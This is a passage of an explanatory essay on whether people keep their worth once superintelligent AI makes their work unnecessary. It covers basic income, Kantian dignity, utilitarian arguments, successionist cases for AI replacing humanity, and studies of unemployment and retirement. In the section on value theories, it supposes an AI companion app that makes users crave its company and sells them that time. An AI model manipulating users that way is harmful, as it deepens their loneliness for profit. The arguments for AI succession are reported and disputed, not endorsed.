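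Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a solution is right. But answers to political questions can rarely be checked this way. People could instead ask several AIs with different owners and look for disagreements. This would work only if the AIs didn't make the same mistakes and their owners didn't have the same interests.

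### Public ownership, basic income and capital taxes

Drago and Laine would prefer to keep people economically useful, by developing AI that makes workers more productive and giving everyone control of their own AI. Trammell and Patel think this cannot work permanently, because the higher wages rose, the more companies would gain by replacing workers. The other main proposals would give people an income even if their work is no longer needed.

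One proposal is for the public to own some of the compute, or shares in the companies that use it. Norway's oil fund is a model, with investments of over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. In a calculation described in a comment on Kulveit's post, AI could pay for a basic income at a much lower level of capability if the public owned about 33% of AI profits. Trammell and Patel write that a state could own all the capital without planning the economy, because competing AI firms could still decide what to produce. The main objection is that whoever controlled the state would then control everyone's income and would not need the public's taxes.

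A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Kulveit and colleagues object that it would give the state leverage over the people who depend on the payments. A government funded by its citizens' taxes loses money if they stop working in protest, whereas one that pays its citizens saves money if it stops paying protesters. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI companies to fund the payments might fall behind countries that didn't.

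*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) found that sharing out a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing out a small part can trigger it. Payments directly to people were the most effective at preventing conflict. If AI wealth works the same way, a token basic income could lead to more conflict than no basic income at all.

Taxes on capital could pay for either scheme, but investors can move their money. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all returns into the other. If returns are 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of the capital as the first in about a decade. If returns are 100%, this takes no more than a year. Norway could tax its oil heavily because nobody could move the oilfields, but robot factories that needed no local workers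 could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a common tax, though they expect this to become harder, since a country that refused might attract enough capital to outgrow all the others combined.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Trammell and Patel object that land and other natural resources currently receive only about 5% of income, so taxing them could not do much to limit inequality. The tax could still support people. If average income grew tenfold and natural resources still received 5% of it, taxing all of that share and dividing it equally would give everyone about half of today's average income.

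## Whether a person's worth depends on what they contribute

Dividends or a basic income could keep people comfortable without giving anyone a reason to think that people matter. If a being's worth is what it contributes, which is premise 5 of the argument for worthlessness, people would stop mattering once they had nothing left to contribute.

### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. He wrote that "skill and industry in labor have a market price", because they serve people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price", because people enjoy them. Keeping promises and helping others on principle have dignity.

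In Kant's terms, machines that could do all work would lower the price of a bricklayer's skill by providing a cheap equivalent. They would also lower the price of a comedian's wit if audiences came to like a machine's jokes as much. Dignity would not change, because it never depended on results. If a man sets out to visit his sick brother as he promised and a flood stops him, his faithfulness still has worth, because that worth lies in the principle he acted on.

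Kant bases dignity on autonomy. A rational being can ask whether everyone could act on the principle it is following, and can hold itself to the answer. He concludes that anyone who can do this is an end in themselves, and that others must never treat them merely as a means. An employer who uses a bricklayer's labour must still treat her as more than a source of labour.

Ralf Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status, not an amount of value. Citizenship works similarly, since a brilliant new citizen doesn't make anyone else less of a citizen. On this reading, a machine a million times as capable as a person would not have a million times the dignity. But it might have the same dignity as a person, because Kant's argument applies to all rational beings, not only humans.

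### Two distinctions that premise 5 runs together

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard points out that philosophers often confuse two questions about value. One is whether something's value is final or instrumental. The other is whether its value is intrinsic, coming from the thing itself, or extrinsic, coming from something else.

Something can be valuable because of its relation to something else without being valuable for its use. The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation has extrinsic value, because an identical pen without that history would be worth little, but people may treasure it without wanting to write with it. *A Distinction in Value*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, argues that things and even people can have final value, or value for their own sake, because of their relations to something else. Rae Langton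 (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, doubts that anyone values the pen for its own sake, but agrees that extrinsic value need not be instrumental. A man can value his wedding ring because of his marriage without using it for anything.

So someone who stops being useful loses only their instrumental value. A defender of premise 5 would have to show that they had no other kind, which is difficult. If a cook matters only because she feeds a builder, and the builder only because he houses a teacher, the chain must end in something that matters for its own sake. If it ends with the superintelligence, the defender has to explain why the superintelligence can matter without contributing to anything and the cook can't.

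A defender could reply that only knowledge or beauty matters for its own sake, and that people and machines matter only as means of producing it. This view is consistent, but it implies that torturing someone would be bad only if it reduced the amount of knowledge or beauty.

### An infant, a retired miner and a last speaker

Today, premise 5 can give tolerable answers about people who don't work. If past and future contributions count, a newborn matters because they will probably grow up to have a job, and a retired miner matters because he dug coal for forty years.

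Future work does not seem to be the reason babies matter. If it were, a baby born after superintelligent machines took over, who would never do work that anyone needed, would matter less than a baby born early enough to have a career. Almost nobody would accept that about two babies who were alike in every other way.

Infants are a problem for Kant's view too. He attributes dignity to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality", and a newborn can't make a promise or follow a principle. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost the ability to do either. One reply is that the infant will develop the capacity, but that doesn't apply to a baby with a fatal illness.

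In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard considers the related objection that valuing people for their capacity to choose rationally leaves out other sentient beings. She replies in her later book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that when people seek food or avoid pain, they treat what is good for them as worth pursuing, and they do this as creatures whose lives can go well or badly, not only as reasoners. Other animals are such creatures too, as are infants and people with dementia, whose claim to be valued would remain however much machines advanced.

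The case of a language's last speaker is a test of whether a person's worth depends on what others can learn from her. Marie Smith Jones, the last fluent speaker of Eyak, an Alaskan language, died in 2008 after working for years with the linguist Michael Krauss, who compiled an Eyak dictionary. If he had recorded everything she knew, linguists would have had nothing more to learn from her, but it would still be absurd to conclude that her death was no loss. As the last person who spoke Eyak, she may also have had the kind of special value that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe. She would have lost that value if a student had become fluent from the recordings, but she would have mattered just as much as a person.

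An ASI that had learned everything people could tell it would put all of humanity in her position.

### Minds that feel more

Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, can explain why infants matter, because infants can suffer. Many early utilitarians were hedonists, who believe that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick gave perhaps the most thorough accounts of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. On this view, an unemployable person's toothache is as bad as a surgeon's, so premise 5 is false.

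But utilitarians can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that a person's worth depends on what they contribute. Suppose a person uses 2,400 watts, about the world average, while an artificial mind uses 24 watts and enjoys life twice as much. The energy that supports the person could support 100 of these minds, and together they would have 200 times the person's happiness. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), call beings this good at turning resources into well-being "super-beneficiaries".

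Nobody knows whether a machine can feel anything, and if it can't, the 100 minds would have no happiness. But this uncertainty may not be enough to protect people, because even with a 1% chance that the machines were conscious, their expected happiness would be twice the person's.

A better reply is that happiness is important because it is good for people, who matter for their own sake. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, distinguishes between things we have reason to act for the sake of and things that only add value to something larger. If people mattered only in the second way, they would be containers for happiness, and a happier person would always be a good replacement for a less happy one. Parents don't think of a child like this, and wouldn't exchange a fairly happy daughter for a happier one even if total happiness went up.

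The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new happy people. On this view, the happiness the 100 minds would have is no reason to create them. Once they existed, though, their happiness would count too, and they might have a strong claim to the energy.

### The case for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics*, gives the most careful argument that people should make way for artificial minds:

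1. We will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness, but without our diseases and cruelty.
2. It is wrong to benefit ourselves slightly by making future generations much worse off, even if our choice affects who those generations will be.
3. No clear line separates this from a duty to make future generations much better off when it costs us comparatively little.
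4. Artificial minds could live much better lives than humans and use fewer resources.
5. So people should let their species die out and leave the resources to artificial successors.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have artificial companions. He leaves open whether people are obliged to let humanity end this way or whether it would merely be good of them.

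He answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make life better, designers could give artificial minds the best amount of both. Medicine might improve humans, but their bodies would still need farmland. If diversity is valuable, artificial minds could differ from each other more than people do, and a few small human communities could remain. He suggests that sceptics should deny that we could create such minds or know that we had created them, identify something irreplaceable about people, or argue that we owe future generations very little.

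Step 4 is weaker if resources are plentiful. If artificial minds could use the rest of the solar system, as in Musk's argument for leaving Earth to people, replacing people would hardly increase the number of good lives. Replacement may also harm living people more than Shiller allows, since many of them very much want children and grandchildren.

As a more general reply, the philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested in *Rescuing Conservatism* that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something slightly more valuable. A museum that sold every painting as soon as it could buy a better one would have misunderstood why people care about paintings. So a better replacement isn't automatically a sufficient reason to let humans die out, though this doesn't show that humans should survive no matter what.

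### Worthy successors

People who want AI to inherit the future are often called successionists, and most of their arguments don't depend on humans being useless. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*). He regarded the machines as descendants, and parents don't become worthless when their children overtake them.

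Eric Dietrich argues on moral grounds in *Homo sapiens 2.0* that people should build machines with only the better parts of human nature and then leave the world to them, because evolution left people with a tendency to treat each other terribly. Some successionists also hope that humanity's replacements will be morally better. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a New York symposium about a "Worthy Successor", where a former congressman wanted AI to remain a tool and the organiser told him that most of the room disagreed.

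Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave Patel four reasons to think succession is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He accepted that the successors might be technologically augmented humans.

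Separately, Sutton argues that succession would be good. He points to the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing intelligence by design. He thinks people should be proud of this and says they can choose to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, because people would be alarmed to learn that future humans would be Nazis. Sutton agrees that people should try to make the future good, and wants any change to be voluntary.

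| Argument | Why people should or will give way | Does it need premise 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Building superintelligence may be humanity's purpose | It comes closest, because it defines purpose by contribution |
| Total utilitarianism | Other minds may get more happiness from the same resources | No |
| Shiller | Artificial lives could be better | No |
| Dietrich | Machines could behave better | No |
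| Sutton | More intelligent beings will gain power | No |

Even Arena's essay does not assert premise 5. It describes aliens arriving in 10,000 years to find only AI, and suggests that humanity's role might have been to create minds able to discover the meaning of existence. People could have had that role and still mattered for their own sake.

The case for replacing humans also permits less than the claim that they would be worthless. Shiller and Sutton discuss who should live in the future, and both reject imposing replacement on people. Premise 5 is about people who already exist. If it were true, there would be nothing wrong with neglecting them once they stopped being useful.

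Some critics simply take humanity's side. A commenter on *There are two moral worldviews* compares this to loving one's family, which doesn't require strangers to love them too. The comparison justifies only limited favouritism, since a father may save his own child first from a fire but may not burn down a neighbour's house to keep his child warm.

John Danaher has argued that creating artificial offspring could make human lives more meaningful, because our lives get part of their meaning from the expectation that others like us will live after we die. In his argument, successors matter partly for what they do for people, which is nearly the reverse of premise 5.

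### Labour and flourishing as measures of value

Two economic theories published in 2026 define value after AGI in opposite ways. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, starts from the Marxist assumption that only human labour creates new value. Machines pass on the value that went into making them, but add none. Surplus value, the source of profit, is then

surplus value = (φ − w)(1 − α)L

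where φ is the value that a unit of labour creates, w is its wage, L is the total number of units of work, and α is the share of them that machines do. Suppose L is 100, φ is $30 and w is $20. The existing equipment costs $1,000, and replacing each unit of labour costs another $5.

| Share of work done by machines | New value | Wages | Surplus value | Profit as a share of capital and wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
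| 0% | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 33% |
| 90% | $300 | $200 | $100 | 6% |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

New kinds of human work could delay this outcome by increasing L. But if machines eventually did all the work, including the new kinds, no new value would be created, even if food and medicine were plentiful.

That conclusion follows from the assumption about labour. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, fully automated production earns a great deal for the owners of compute. Song's theory also doesn't support premise 5, because it measures the value of commodities, not people. If anything, it implies that a superintelligent machine would create no value however much it produced.

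Ruan defines value as what a system, institution or investment adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Ruan also takes into account who benefits and environmental limits, and holds that some losses are too serious for gains elsewhere to make up for. If everyone's income tripled but nobody could leave home without permission, Ruan would not count the extra income as compensation.

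The definition also allows for AI that changes what people want. Suppose a companion app makes its users crave more time with it, then sells them that time. The app satisfies a preference and earns a profit, so economists who measured only sales would call it a success, even though it may leave its users lonelier than they would have been without it.

In Ruan's theory, machines and institutions are the contributors, and people are the ones they contribute to. This reverses premise 5 without refuting it, because Ruan assumes that human flourishing matters. The theory initially covers only people and the planet, and Ruan accepts that it would need revising if AIs turned out to be sentient. A successionist could therefore agree with most of it and still ask why humans should get most of the resources.

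### Worth without a sense of worth

People can matter without feeling that they do. In 1791 Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied Kant's philosophy, wrote to him in despair after a love affair ended. In a second letter she described a "vast emptiness" and said she almost found herself "superfluous, unnecessary". She had no trouble doing her duty, but nothing interested her.

Langton uses von Herbert's case against Korsgaard's later view that people give themselves value by valuing themselves. If that were right, von Herbert would have lost her value when she stopped seeing any in herself. Langton thinks that can't be true, and that Kant would have told von Herbert that her dignity didn't depend on anyone's opinion, including her own. That answer addresses her worth, but she was also asking for something to live for, and people whose work nobody needs might ask for the same thing.

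Restrepo ends his chapter by saying that work has given people both an income and "the sense that they would be missed". He argues that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI their absence would barely affect it.

In the example of office work and repairs, with 40,000 units of compute, losing half the 100 workers reduces output by 29% if machines can do only office work, but by 0.5% if they can also do repairs.

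Even now, few people's absence would noticeably affect the whole economy, since the United States would produce almost exactly as much if any one accountant retired. People notice whether their colleagues, customers or children would miss them. A son could still miss his mother when she is away, even if a machine took over what she does for him. Restrepo's argument is therefore stronger for people who get their sense of being needed mainly from a job.

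### Bostrom and Danaher on life without needed work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy means nobody needs human labour, so people have to fill their time with something else. Deep redundancy means much of what they would do instead is unnecessary too. Someone might take up running to stay healthy, but a drug could keep her healthy without the effort. She might decorate her house, but an AI could predict her tastes and choose better than she could. Even much of parenting could be unnecessary if machines were better at it.

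Bostrom also considers technology that could change people's minds directly. It could easily remove boredom, so a lack of purpose need not make anyone unhappy. Whether such a life would be good is a separate question, and his answer relies on several things that might remain: pleasure, rich experiences, activities people do for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and roles in a culture or relationship that only a particular person can fill. For example, a friend may want you to sing at her wedding even though others sing better.

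Danaher is more enthusiastic about the end of jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for many people because it gives employers power over them, is often insecure, rewards people unfairly, takes over their time and leaves them dissatisfied. But he worries that automation will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines cure diseases and settle political disputes, people may receive good outcomes they had no part in creating.

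His preferred solution is a life built around games, broadly defined to include crafts and other skilled pursuits. In a game, people choose a goal and accept rules that make it harder to reach. For example, a golfer who carried the ball to the hole by hand wouldn't be playing golf. Better machines wouldn't make such activities pointless, just as they haven't made chess pointless.

Games may not satisfy everyone, because some people want their efforts to leave something behind. In *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008), Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec paid people to assemble toy figures, paying less for each new one. People built 10.6 figures on average when the finished ones stayed on the desk, but 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart in front of them while they built the next. However, the experiment measured how long people worked for money, so the result may not apply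 to games. Many people enjoy completing a jigsaw even though they take it apart afterwards.

### Unemployment, retirement and lottery prizes

Losing work usually makes people unhappier. After the main factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, residents had far more free time but borrowed only about half as many library books (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, *Marienthal*, 1933). *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of those with jobs. Part of the gap exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that followed the same people over time found that losing a job harmed their mental health and finding one improved it.

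Most people who become unemployed lose income as well as work, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate them, with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some got paid work, and others got the same amount of money without work. The work improved psychological well-being much more than the money did, and 66% of those who worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is strong evidence that work provides more than income, but the refugees had very little else to do, and the experiment doesn't show whether they valued being needed or just having a routine and company.

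Evidence from Germany suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectations. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed long-term unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, since they were already out of work, but they became more satisfied with their lives once they could call themselves retired. People who retired from a job showed no such change on average. If unemployment hurts partly because others expect people to work, being without a job should hurt less when nobody has one.

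The evidence on whether retirement harms health is mixed. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rose by about 2% just after they turned 62, when they could first claim a Social Security pension. If the whole increase was among the roughly one in ten who stopped working at that age, their risk of death rose by about 20%. But Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017) studied Dutch civil servants who unexpectedly got the chance to retire early, and found that retiring early lowered men's chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. The effect probably depends on the job people leave and what they do afterwards.

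Most lottery winners work only slightly less after they win. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, or $1,100 for a prize of $100,000. Many prizes were too small to retire on, so this doesn't prove that the winners loved their jobs. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes increased winners' satisfaction with their lives for more than a decade, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Unearned money didn't ruin the winners' lives, but they could still choose to do work that other people needed.

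Everyone in these studies lived in a society that depended on human labour. Retired people can feel they have earned a rest, and lottery winners can go back to work if they get bored. People born after superintelligence might escape the shame of unemployment, because their neighbours wouldn't have jobs either, but they would have no career to look back on.
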